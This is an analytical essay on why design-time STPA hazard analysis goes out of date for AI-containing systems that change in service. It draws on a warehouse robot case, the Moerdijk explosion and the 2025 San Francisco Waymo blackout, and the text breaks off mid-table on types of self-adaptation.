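# Limits of Design-Time Hazard Analysis for Sociotechnical Systems with AI That Changes in Operation

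## What STPA does before a system enters service

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which people work out, before any accident, how a system could cause harm. Engineers carry it out on aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and factory machinery, mostly while the design is still on paper and flaws are cheap to fix. They record in writing what must not happen, how it could happen, and what the design or operating rules must include to address it.

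Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote its handbook. Analysts use it to look for unsafe control as well as broken parts. Control is unsafe when a person or a computer gives, withholds or mistimes a command in a way that can make the system dangerous, even if every component works. Like any hazard analysis, STPA relies on a description of the system and its surroundings at one date. After a system that contains AI enters service, the system and the people who work with it tend to change, which makes that description less accurate.

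Many of these systems are sociotechnical, meaning their behaviour depends on people, organisations and rules as much as on equipment. Leveson and Thomas describe how Peper (2017) applied STPA in an aircraft factory that was introducing robots and automated ground vehicles. The vehicles had scanners to stop them short of obstacles. Workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed such scanners when a malfunction kept them from their tasks and they were falling behind schedule. Nothing on the vehicle showed that the scanners were off, so the next operator could drive it believing it would stop by itself. An analysis of the vehicle alone would have missed one of the causes, the production schedule. The team of eight finished the analysis in three weeks, with about 300 hours of work.

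### Losses, hazards and constraints

A warehouse robot can illustrate the method's four steps. The example comes from *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), which Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented at an MIT workshop in March 2026. Its framework is a proposal still in development, and the figures are scenario values and targets, not results from a working warehouse.

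The robot moves shelving pods and single items between storage and picking stations, around the clock, on floors it shares with people. Its top speed is 2.0 m/s. It has a laser scanner (LiDAR) that scans 30 times a second out to about 25 m, and a forward-facing depth camera. A neural network uses data from both to estimate what objects are nearby and where they are. The designers define the robot's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they intend it for, as a structured indoor layout with lighting between 1,000 and 10,000 lux and no more than 40 robots in a zone.

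The analysts first define the purpose of the analysis. A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, and Negri lists three: a worker injured or killed, damage to the building or equipment, and downtime. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. The hazard considered here for worker injury is the robot moving at speed near people.

The wording of a hazard matters more than one might expect. "Brake failure" would not do, Leveson and Thomas explain, because it names a cause, and analysts who start from one cause easily overlook the rest. "Robot near a person" is not much better. A robot that shares a floor with pickers is near people all day, and a hazard has to be a state the system can do its job without. (Negri does list close proximity to a worker as a hazard in its own right, and it is harder to work with for this reason.)

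Analysts invert the hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. The robot may travel at no more than 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person, and no more than 0.5 m/s within 1 m. A second constraint is that it must always stay further from any person than its braking distance. Neither constraint specifies a sensor or an algorithm, because the handbook warns that choosing a solution early can hide a better one.

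### The control structure and the process model

The second step is to draw the control structure, a model of who or what controls what. Commands run downward and feedback runs upward. The robot's baseline version has three levels. A human operator at the top sets missions, configuration and the limits of the ODD. The navigation controller in the middle consists of the AI perception software, a path planner, a motion controller and a simple safety logic. The physical robot is at the bottom.

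Drawing the control structure already exposes weaknesses. The operator gets only periodic logs, so nobody in charge can tell in real time that perception is getting worse. The safety logic has only two settings, normal running and emergency stop.

Every controller in such a diagram acts on a process model, which is what it believes about the state of the thing it controls. In a person this is usually called a mental model. In software "belief" is shorthand for stored values. The motion controller's loop runs as follows:

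1. The laser scanner and camera measure the surroundings.
2. The neural network turns the measurements into a "world state", which records the objects nearby, their positions and their kinds.
3. The motion controller applies its rule to the world state: if there is a person within braking distance, command a stop.
4. The wheels and brakes respond, the robot's position changes, and the sensors measure again.

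The controller gets information about the floor only through step 2, so a person who is on the floor but missing from the world state will not cause a stop.

In one of Negri's scenarios, for example, some staff wear yellow vests, and the network's training data did not prepare it for them. The scanner, camera and brakes work, the network computes what its weights determine, and the motion controller applies its rule correctly. But the network classifies a person in a yellow vest as some other kind of object with high confidence, so no stop command follows. Negri describes this as a flawed process model with no component failure.

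STPA is based on an accident model that covers such cases, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) presents STAMP as an extension of older models in which accidents come from parts that fail. In STAMP, an accident happens because the system did not enforce a safety constraint. The reason can be a broken part, a wrong process model, missing feedback, or two controllers working against each other. A controller may be a program, an operator, a manager or a regulator.

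Accidents of this kind predate AI. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, published in April 2026, Leveson describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. The liquid in a separation vessel rose past its limit, and a protection system closed the discharge line to keep liquid out of the flare. Closing the line also trapped the gas, and pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it until the reactor exploded. The protection devices had all worked as designed. Operators and designers shared a process model in which ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. The operators also had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and they added heat because they thought the start-up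 was going too slowly.

### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analysts take each command in the control structure and ask when it would be unsafe. The four possibilities are withholding it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete. Whether a command is unsafe depends on its context, since designers would not have included a command that was unsafe in every context. Negri finds nine unsafe control actions for the robot, and three of them illustrate this pattern.

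| Command | How it is unsafe | Context | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Not given | A person is within braking distance | Contact or near contact; injury |
| Reduce speed | Not given | A person is within 2 m | Robot at speed near people; injury |
| Stop | Kept up too long | Nobody is present | Robot unable to move; downtime |

Fixing one of the two entries for the stop command can make the other worse. A designer could prevent missed stops by making the robot halt at anything doubtful, but the fleet would then block its own aisles.

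Negri's own wording adds a cause to each of these contexts, such as an input unlike the training data or a misclassified object. The handbook advises analysts to describe only the actual conditions in the context and leave causes to the next step, where they can look for all of them. Two of the nine entries also concern the world state that the perception software passes on, which is probably feedback rather than a command in the handbook's terms. This makes little difference, because an analyst who classifies a late world state as feedback will find the same problem in the next step.

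### Loss scenarios, and what older methods would find

In the fourth step, analysts work out how the unsafe control actions could come about and how a safe command could fail to take effect. The yellow vests could lead to a missing stop, which is an unsafe control action. Radio interference could make a safe command fail by blocking the operator's emergency stop message. Because the robot never acknowledges messages, the loss would go undetected at both ends. Negri gives nine selected scenarios, including slow drift in the network's accuracy and growth of the fleet beyond its planned size.

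In another scenario, a second robot passes and blocks the laser scanner's view for 67 milliseconds, during which a person steps into the blind spot. The blockage lasts two sweeps of the scanner, or 13 cm of travel at full speed. The control structure would not have suggested this scenario. Control structures show who commands whom, but as Leveson and Thomas point out, they do not usually capture physical closeness, so somebody on the team has to think of the passing robot.

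A crowded scene best shows how STPA differs from its predecessors, because the robot can miss its response-time target while every component is within its specification. With 15 people and 8 robots in the scene, the total delay before the robot responds reaches 116 milliseconds, compared with Negri's target of 100. At 2.0 m/s, the robot travels 23 cm in that time instead of 20 cm. Whether the extra 3 cm matters depends on how much margin the braking distance includes.

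In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work from the bottom up, listing how each part could fail and tracing the effects. Fault tree analysis starts at an unwanted event and works down through its possible causes, usually to component failures. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to think of deviations from the intended design. In the crowded scene no part has failed, so there is nothing obvious to enter in an FMEA table or at the foot of a fault tree. A HAZOP team might find the problem by asking about "more" people. The case of the yellow vests is less clear-cut, because *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of FMEA for software that covers incorrect behaviour as well as breakdown, and an analyst using it could well write down "labels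 a person as something else".

Leveson and Thomas overstate STPA's advantage when they write that in every comparison it found all the scenarios found by the older methods and many others. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both. In her 2026 paper, Leveson is more careful about comparisons with HAZOP, noting that few are scientific and that in many the STPA team was inexperienced or the system very simple. The best one she knows of, by Jamal and colleagues, concerns a fertiliser plant that later had a hydrogen fire. An expert HAZOP team had produced 436 recommended actions but overlooked a missing valve cut-off that contributed to the fire. An STPA team less than half the size, with less than half the time and no knowledge of the fire, identified the causes. This comparison covers only one plant,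 and the account comes from STPA's inventor. It gives some reason to expect STPA to do better on automation and interactions between controllers, but no reason to think that it makes the other methods redundant.

### What the analysis delivers

At the end of the analysis, the team has constraints, requirements and scenarios, each linked back to a loss. The team derives constraints on single controllers by inverting the unsafe control actions. For example, the motion controller must command a lower speed when a person is within 2 m. Requirements add numbers that a test can check. Negri derives eight requirements, including one that the system must issue the stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person in 95% of cases, and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. Testers can build test cases from the scenarios.

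An outsider can use the links to check the work, and in the robot's case doing so reveals two gaps. One of the nine unsafe control actions is a stop command that comes too late, with a delay of 150 milliseconds, but the requirement permits that same delay in up to one case in twenty. If crowded scenes slow the software down, the slow cases will cluster where the robot could hit the most people.

The other gap concerns the speed limit near people. Negri traces that hazard to a single requirement, which makes the robot slow to 0.5 m/s within 2.0 seconds when it meets unfamiliar input, drift or a degraded sensor. None of the eight requirements makes a robot that is working normally slow down for a person 2 m away. At full speed, the robot also travels 4 m in 2.0 seconds, twice the width of the zone. Gaps like these are common in unfinished work and easy to fix once someone has followed the links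 between hazards and requirements.

### Kinds of runtime AI

Runtime AI is an AI component that helps control a system while it operates. A model that engineers used to design the robot's chassis would not count. A system is adaptive if its behaviour changes during operation in response to data or experience, whether the software changes itself, engineers change it, or people change how they use it. A system can have either property without the other, and which it has affects what a design-time analysis can get wrong.

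The first case is a frozen model in changing surroundings. The network's weights are the same on day 500 as on day one, while the lighting, the clothing and the stacks of pallets around it change. The analysis still describes the component correctly, but its description of the surroundings is now wrong.

Engineers may instead retrain the model at intervals. Each release then puts a new component into an existing box of the control structure, but engineers at least have a date on which to check it and an earlier version to compare it with. An average can still hide a decline in performance. Negri requires perception to detect at least 98% of hazards over 50,000 test scenarios, and a new release could meet that requirement while getting worse at recognising, say, people who are kneeling.

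A model that learns in service has no release date. If each robot learns from its own aisles, a zone of 40 robots may soon contain 40 different models, none of which exactly matches the model tested before service.

A language model that plans actions raises a different difficulty, even if its weights never change. The third step of STPA starts from a list of commands, but a planner receives a goal in ordinary language and composes a sequence of commands to reach it. The sequence can depend on how somebody phrased the goal and on the results of earlier commands. The four ways a command can be unsafe still apply to each command, but one of them concerns order, and just ten commands allow 100,000 possible sequences of five. Analysts cannot go through these one by one. They can instead analyse which commands the rest of the system will accept from the planner, and in which states.

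Some researchers have begun to apply STPA to the most capable general-purpose models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that this can be useful even though nobody can fully interpret such a model's inner workings, because hazards also arise from events and interactions in the system around it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a kind of constraint that the warehouse robot lacks. Safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times, and if they fall short, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict what the model may do. Analysts can write this constraint before the system enters service, but only the people and equipment in operation can satisfy it.

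### Why "design-time" is a habit

Teams have good reason to do STPA early. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate by Frola and Miller that 70 to 90% of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the concept stage, after which changes become very expensive or impossible. The handbook introduces STPA as a way to analyse, during development, the causes of accidents.

STPA also applies after a system enters service. Designers pass the scenarios they could not eliminate to the operators, who need their own controls for them. Every planned change must go through a hazard analysis. For unplanned changes, the handbook relies on leading indicators, which are signs that an assumption behind the design no longer holds. *Engineering a Safer World* has a chapter on controlling safety during operations. "Design-time" therefore describes how people commonly use STPA, although the method does not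 limit its use to that period.

Negri objects that the classical safety standards for machinery treat validation as something done once, which does not suit robots that run on machine learning. The objection is fair, but switching to STPA does not answer it, because a team that works through the four steps, files the result and never reopens it makes the same assumption.

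## How a sound analysis stops being true in operation

A team can carry out all four steps of STPA without making a mistake and still have an inaccurate analysis a year later, because the robot, building or way of working it describes has changed. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings. AI components make such changes easier to overlook, because a robot whose perception has become less accurate may drive as smoothly as before.

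### The surroundings change

In one of Negri's scenarios, the colour temperature of the warehouse lighting rises over three months from 4,000 kelvin, a neutral white, to 5,500 kelvin, which is closer to daylight. He gives no reason for the shift, but a maintenance crew replacing old lamps a few at a time could cause it. The accuracy of the robot's perception falls from 98.2% to 91.7%, which means it makes 83 errors in every thousand judgements instead of 18, or 4.6 times as many.

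The ODD does not rule this out, because it specifies lighting only by brightness. The network's accuracy also depends on at least one other property of the light, its colour temperature. A bluish lamp can be exactly as bright as the yellowish one it replaces, so the robot can stay within its stated conditions for the whole three months, and a supervisor checking with a light meter would find nothing wrong.

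Negri labels the scenario "concept drift", a term that strictly means a change in the relation between an input and the right answer. Many engineers would call it data drift, because only the images have changed and a person under bluer light is still a person. The labels on the old images are still correct after data drift, so engineers can keep those images in the training set and add new ones. After concept drift, they would have to relabel or discard some of the old images.

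If accuracy falls at a steady rate and measures the same thing as Negri's requirement of 98% detection, the robot would break that requirement on about the third day, and the baseline design has no monitor that would detect this. Negri does propose adding a monitor, with an investigation whenever an indicator worsens by more than 5%. At the same rate of decline, accuracy would take about ten weeks to fall that far, and by then errors would be nearly four times as frequent as at the start. An alarm based on the error rate would use the same data but go off much earlier.

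Other changes happen within a shift. The robot works out its position by comparing what its sensors detect with a map that it builds as it goes (simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM). When somebody moves a stack of pallets, the estimated position can be wrong by more than 0.2 m, and nothing in the baseline design makes the robot work out its position again. A monthly review could catch changes in the lamps, but it would come too late for pallets moved during a shift.

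The robot's hardware can also deteriorate unnoticed. In another scenario, the laser scanner's signal-to-noise ratio drops from 35 to 18 decibels, a fifty-fold loss, without triggering an alarm.

### The AI component changes

Engineers who discover the lighting problem will probably retrain the network on images taken under the new lamps. This should restore its accuracy, but the robot will then be running a network that the safety analysts have never examined.

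Retraining the perception network could change when the robot moves, as one of Negri's unsafe control actions suggests. In it, the motion controller commands the robot to resume moving while a person is still 0.8 m away, because the perception software's confidence score has recovered. If the retrained network is more accurate than the old one and also more confident on average, the robot would start moving again sooner after each stop, perhaps with a person still beside it. Comparing the motion controller's code before and after retraining would not reveal this change, because the code would be identical.

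Chemical plants have the same problem with materials. The belief behind the Moerdijk explosion, that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, had once been correct. According to Leveson, scientists had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell installations, where special conditions prevented an explosion. The hazard analysts at Moerdijk were relying on a sound result about a catalyst the plant no longer used. A team makes the same mistake when it relies on last year's test results for this year's network, which is easy to do if the software's name has not changed.

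### The system grows

Negri's fleet grows from 20 robots to 50, and latency, the delay before a robot responds, rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 2.0 m/s, a robot used to travel 4 cm during this delay and now travels 36 cm. If the designers calculated the braking distance with the old delay, every robot needs 32 cm more than they allowed, about ten times the overrun in the crowded scene described earlier. No robot has broken down or changed its software. The new delay also exceeds the 150 milliseconds that Negri assumes elsewhere for an overloaded fleet, which is the longest delay his requirements permit.

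The presentation gives two different limits on fleet size. The growth scenario describes a system designed for 20 robots, while the ODD allows 40 in a zone. These figures may refer to different things, but if they are comparable, a zone with 30 robots is within the ODD yet has 50% more robots than the system was designed for. If latency rose linearly between the two values given, it would exceed the 100-millisecond target at about 35 robots, still within the ODD. Delays in overloaded systems more often stay low and then climb steeply, in which case latency would exceed the target at a higher number of robots.

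It is also unclear why adding thirty robots would slow each one down, since each carries its own processor and does not depend on remote computers for safety. Perhaps each scan contains more moving objects to classify, or the robots compete for the same radio channels. Depending on the cause, the remedy could be a faster processor, a better network or a smaller fleet.

Fleet growth also makes rare encounters more common. Twenty robots form 190 possible pairs and fifty form 1,225, so on the same floor there would be many more opportunities for one robot to block another's scanner while a person steps into the blind spot.

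Engineers can also rearrange how a system's parts work together without enlarging it. Negri lists integration with fleet management software among the next steps for the framework. That software might assign routes, in which case each robot's own path planner would share the job with a second controller. The baseline control structure does not include this controller, so the diagram would be out of date even though an analyst checking it line by line would find each line still correct.

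### People adapt their work

The factory workers in Peper's study who bypassed the scanners on their vehicles were behind schedule. Leveson mentions worse cases of the same kind. The chemical plant at Bhopal, India, had many layers of protection, including refrigeration, but economic pressure led it to turn some of them off before the 1984 gas disaster. At BP's Texas City refinery, which exploded in 2005, the company had put off maintenance until alarms and level sensors no longer worked, and people had placed trailers too close to a unit that handled dangerous materials. A hazard analysis that assumed working alarms and no trailers near the unit could have been accurate when it was written.

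In the warehouse, adaptation would probably begin with the robot's unnecessary stops. Pickers who lose time to these stops will look for ways around the robot. After a hundred uneventful encounters, some will reasonably conclude that it always gives way, and will step out in front of it without looking. They will then enter the braking distance more often than the designers estimated, and rely more heavily on a network that might not recognise them. None of Negri's nine selected scenarios involves this kind of adaptation, perhaps because the analysts would have had to predict what workers would learn from a robot that did not yet share their floor.

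Adaptation is hard for managers to see because it fills gaps they have left. Leveson reports that operators at Moerdijk wrote the start-up instructions without the experience to do so, and that safety engineers never reviewed the instructions. The operators also regarded alarms and pressure swings during start-up as normal. A manager who checked only that written instructions existed would have found nothing wrong.

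### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights, which the vehicles treat as four-way stops. In some cases, a vehicle must also get confirmation from a remote human agent before proceeding. According to Waymo's statement *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days after the outage, the company had introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

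The rule is sensible for a single car, but it works only as long as agents answer promptly, which requires that not too many vehicles ask at once. In ordinary traffic, vehicles meet puzzling situations mostly independently, so a team of agents sized for average demand plus some margin can keep up. But a power cut gives hundreds of vehicles the same reason to ask in the same hour.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that traffic signals were failing from noon and that its vehicles had no notable trouble with them for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual volume. Answers slowed, and some vehicles waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96% of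 these stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. By the company's earlier count, its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The city's transport agency replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo vehicle stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because a suspension prevents new trips but does not clear the vehicles already on the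 street. The agency concedes that its records cannot cleanly separate the vehicles' effects from those of the power cut. It also believes the records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

The hotline was the city's backup for a vehicle in the wrong place, and it became hard to reach on the same evening for the same reason. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, summarised a hearing of March 2026 at which Waymo said that the surge in requests had delayed its answers to first responders as well as to vehicles. In a diagram the two safeguards might look independent, but both depended on Waymo having enough people free. (The summary also gives the number of stalled robotaxis as over 1,500, apparently mistaking stops for vehicles.)

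About 70 people are on duty at any time to help Waymo's whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Even if no car in any other city needed help, that is one person for every 12 vehicles that passed through the blackout area. Seven thousand signals over the six hours before the suspension come to about 19 a minute, and only some of them led to a request. Seventy people could plausibly have handled that load if it had arrived evenly, so the bunching of requests probably caused much of the problem. Outsiders cannot check this, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or how long its vehicles had blocked traffic. CBS News also blames the loss of the mobile network, which would have cut vehicles off from the remote staff. Waymo did not mention this in its explanation to the regulator.

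Observers disagreed about what should change. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), wants regulators to ensure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told CBS News that the vehicles could have pulled over without a connection, and that the rules had made them depend on one. More remote staff would shorten a queue but would not help a vehicle that had lost its signal, so the choice between these proposals depends partly on whether the vehicles were waiting for staff or had lost their connection, which nobody has established publicly.

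Waymo has since set up an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context so that they send fewer requests. At the hearing, it mentioned more training for hotline staff and a way to prioritize problems.

The blackout marker needs its own analysis because it reduces human checking in the conditions for which Waymo introduced the checks, when lights are out and other drivers may behave erratically. Reducing the number of stranded vehicles could cause a few more to go when they should wait. Waymo's account of the change gives no estimate of this risk. The warehouse robot's stop command involves the same trade-off.

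Later disruptions had causes that a marker for blackouts does not address. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how vehicles idling in holiday gridlock in July ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. The mayor then asked the state for standards on driverless vehicles in major events and emergencies, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service again in November because several vehicles could not get through flooded streets.

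### Foreseen, missed or outside the model

An outdated analysis can have three quite different failures behind it, and the remedies have little in common.

| Failure | Example from the warehouse | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts foresaw the change, but nobody watched for it | The fleet outgrows the size it was designed for | A count of robots, and someone obliged to act on it |
| Analysts could have foreseen the change but missed it | Staff wear yellow vests | A wider search for scenarios, with people who know the site |
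| The model has no terms for the change | Robots obstruct one another in a diagram that shows one robot | A new model |

Real cases do not always fit one row. The designers of the warehouse robot had foreseen changes in brightness but not in colour, so even conscientious monitoring of the ODD would have measured brightness and missed the changes in colour.

Waymo's case looks mainly like a failure of monitoring. The company knew about dark signals, decided how fast to expand, and could count the requests, yet it added an alert for them only after the outage. In its filing, Waymo calls the outage a novel challenge. SFMTA replies that widespread power cuts are certain to happen and that there had been a warning. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. *California Probes Waymo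 Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, in Mexico Business News, reports that city officials had documented dozens of unexpected stops in the months before the company was approved for commercial service in 2023.

Both sides can be right, because each factor was familiar but their combination at that scale was new. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo's analysts had written down such a combination.

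The table's last row also applies to that evening, because some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, as Bryant Walker Smith noted in a piece for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular vehicles before others, which is difficult if the software and the remote agents treat each vehicle as independent. A control structure with one vehicle and one remote agent cannot describe this deadlock, because it can only show each vehicle correctly waiting for an obstacle to move. The warehouse robot's baseline diagram has the same gap, since it shows one operator above one robot even though the ODD mentions 40.

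An omission from the model is the hardest failure to guard against in operation, because engineers use the model to choose what to monitor. A team that reopens the file every year and checks each box and arrow will confirm them all and still miss the omission, unless somebody asks what is missing.

### Harel's charge against STPA

In the cases so far, people failed to keep an analysis up to date or drew its model too narrowly. Harel (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *STPD*, arguing that STPA cannot cover a complex system in the first place. STPD stands for system-theoretic process design, Harel's proposed extension of STPA.

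One of his arguments is that the number of possible states of a system grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe it. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a warehouse (is a person near, is the scanner clean, is the aisle blocked) have 2³⁰ combinations, a little over a billion. An analyst who examined one per second nonstop would need 34 years, and each additional fact would double the time.

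Harel also argues that engineers using STPA must identify dangerous commands explicitly, and that nobody can list them all in advance. He prefers to define correct operation and hold the system to it, which he takes to be the original idea of STAMP. Any departure from that definition then counts as a deviation, even if no analyst ever thought of it.

The argument from numbers does not apply to STPA, because analysts using it do not go through states one by one. The entry "stop not given while a person is within braking distance" fixes two of the thirty facts and leaves the other 28 open, so it covers 2²⁸ combinations, about 268 million, or a quarter of the total. It is true whether the lamps are yellow or blue and whether the fleet is large or small. Nine such entries can therefore deal with a very large number of situations.

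A short list can still have gaps. Leveson and Thomas's claim that their list is provably complete applies only to the four ways a command can be unsafe. The contexts come from the analysts' knowledge of the system, which no proof covers. The problem is worse in the fourth step, where the team looks for causes. The entry about the missing stop includes people in yellow vests even if nobody thought of vests, but engineers won't retrain the network until somebody thinks of vests, or of clothing in general.

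A team could write "the network misclassifies a person for any reason", which covers every cause but doesn't identify what to repair. It might at least justify a rule that the robot stops for any object in its path, however the network classifies it, though this would cause more needless stops. Harel is therefore wrong about the billion states but largely right that nobody can list every cause.

In Harel's alternative, designers would define a limited number of operating scenarios, each with its permitted actions, and the system would fall back on a restricted safe mode whenever the situation fitted none of them. This has a similar weakness, because it also compresses countless states into classes that someone chose beforehand. The safe mode protects against situations that look unfamiliar to the system, but a robot that had confidently mistaken a person for some other object would stay in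 the scenario for an ordinary working day. Harel accepts that his approach depends on well-chosen scenarios, still needs formal definition and empirical validation, and makes the analysis substantially more complex, because the added means of adapting must also be coordinated and checked.

He also objects that STPA assumes engineers can find most hazards at design time. This is inaccurate about the method, which provides for both planned and unplanned change. The objection has more force when applied to practice, and Leveson's 2026 paper gives some of the evidence. She writes that companies too often skip their own procedures for managing change or apply them loosely, and that Shell did not use its procedures effectively at Moerdijk. Process companies also rely on the wrong warning signs. Many count leaks, which would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent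 decades.

She recommends leading indicators instead, but these work only for assumptions that someone has stated. Stating the assumption would have been easy at Moerdijk, because scientists had tested the claim about the catalyst. But people tend to discover an assumption like "vehicles will request help a few at a time" after it has failed.

### What comparisons of methods have found

There is little evidence on how much STPA misses in practice, so it matters how Jamal and colleagues compared it with HAZOP at the fertiliser plant that later had a fire. According to Leveson, both teams analysed the plant's system for removing carbon dioxide, using only the information available before the plant began operating. Each team included experts with over a decade of experience in its method.

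The two teams found many of the same physical problems, such as blocked valves, but differed on automation and human work. The HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing logic in the automatic controllers, feedback people would need to make safe decisions, or conflicting commands from several controllers. It also gave too little attention to common causes that defeat supposedly independent safeguards. One such cause is the overloaded staff behind both Waymo's confirmation checks and its hotline.

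The study design favours STPA in one respect that Leveson does not discuss. By her account, the HAZOP team did its work before the plant opened, the fire followed, and a second team then applied STPA. The comparison therefore included a hazard that HAZOP was already known to have missed. Had the HAZOP team caught the missing valve cut-off, there might have been no fire and no study. The result shows that STPA can find things that a competent HAZOP team misses, but not how often the reverse happens. Sulaman and colleagues got similar results from FMEA and STPA, which is a further reason not to generalise from one plant.

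It would also help to know whether two STPA teams working separately on the same system would find the same scenarios. Only one team applied each method at the fertiliser plant, so it is unknown whether a second STPA team would have noticed the valve. If the findings depend heavily on who does the analysis, repeating it after a system changes may reveal scenarios that already existed before the change and miss previously identified ones that are still valid. Leveson says that trained analysts' ability to perform the analyses is among the subjects that still need scientific study.

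Counting entries would be a poor way to measure agreement, because a team that classified Negri's two faulty world states as feedback would report seven unsafe control actions instead of nine.

The fertiliser study also does not show how long an STPA stays accurate, because the flaw in the valve logic was part of the design from the start and the researchers judged both methods on what they found in that design. Measuring this would require comparing an old STPA with the system as it runs today and counting the entries that no longer hold.

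### Surprise as the normal case

Resilience engineering, a school of safety research associated with David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, would expect many of them not to hold. Harel adopts a version of its view in which runtime surprise is inherent to complex adaptive systems, so engineers should not treat it as an exception. An organisation that responds to each surprise with a longer list will always be unprepared for the next one. Hollnagel contrasts Safety-I, in which safety means that few things go wrong, with Safety-II, in which it means that as many things as possible go right. On this view, things go right largely because people keep adjusting their work to circumstances, and those same adjustments put an analysis out of date.

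The San Francisco outage offers some support for this view. Firefighters moved vehicles, dispatchers kept calling, and the mayor contacted the company directly. But some of this improvisation had been prepared. As SFMTA describes the routine, a firefighter first tries hand signals, then speaks to the company through the vehicle's external speaker, and may finally receive control of the vehicle to move it. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders. The improvisation also took firefighters away from their normal jobs. The first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. City officials and Waymo both told the March hearing that they rely too much on first responders to move vehicles.

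Leveson's 2026 paper does not address Woods and Hollnagel, with whom she edited a book on resilience engineering in 2006, but its account of Moerdijk contains an answer to them. Management there seems to have relied on the operators to notice anything strange and stop the process. The operators had no training in starting up the plant, so they could not tell whether something was abnormal, and they adapted by adding heat. People can handle a surprise only if they have the information, training and authority to act on it, and working out what these should be is a task for hazard analysis.

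San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, accepts that nobody can predict the next disaster in detail, but it still wants operators of driverless fleets to prepare. Its proposal would require them to write emergency plans, test the plans with public agencies, and update them whenever the fleet or its service area expands. The requirements would scale with the number of vehicles, because a plan that is adequate for a small fleet may be useless for a large one.

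## Deciding which changes need a new hazard analysis

The STPA handbook requires a hazard analysis for every planned change. Peper's team spent about 300 hours on one analysis in the aircraft factory. At that rate, a company would spend 1,200 hours a year on analysis if it retrained its robots' perception network every quarter, and nearly 110,000 if the robots updated themselves every night. Engineers who expect frequent changes therefore have to do most of the analysis once, in advance, and then decide whether it still covers each change.

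*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) sorts the changes a system can make to itself into four types, according to when engineers can show that the result is safe. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) builds these types into STPA.

### Four types of adaptation

A self-adaptive system has two parts. The managed system does the work, such as driving or heating. The managing system monitors the managed system and its surroundings, and changes the managed system's settings. Diemert and Weber call an adaptation safe if neither the settings it can produce nor the switch from one setting to another contributes to a hazard. The switch is easy to forget, but a robot that loaded a new perception network while driving could be momentarily unable to detect anything, even if the old and new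 networks were both excellent.

| Type | What engineers must show before service | Evidence needed in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: the change does not affect safety functions | The change cannot interfere with them | Nothing new |
| I: a choice among options that are safe in all intended conditions | Each option is safe throughout the ODD; the managing system applies only these options, and switches safely | Nothing new |
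| II: a choice among options that are safe only under stated conditions | Each option is safe under its own conditions; the managing system applies only these options, and switches safely | The conditions for the current option hold, and the system can handle a departure from them or a departure is very unlikely |
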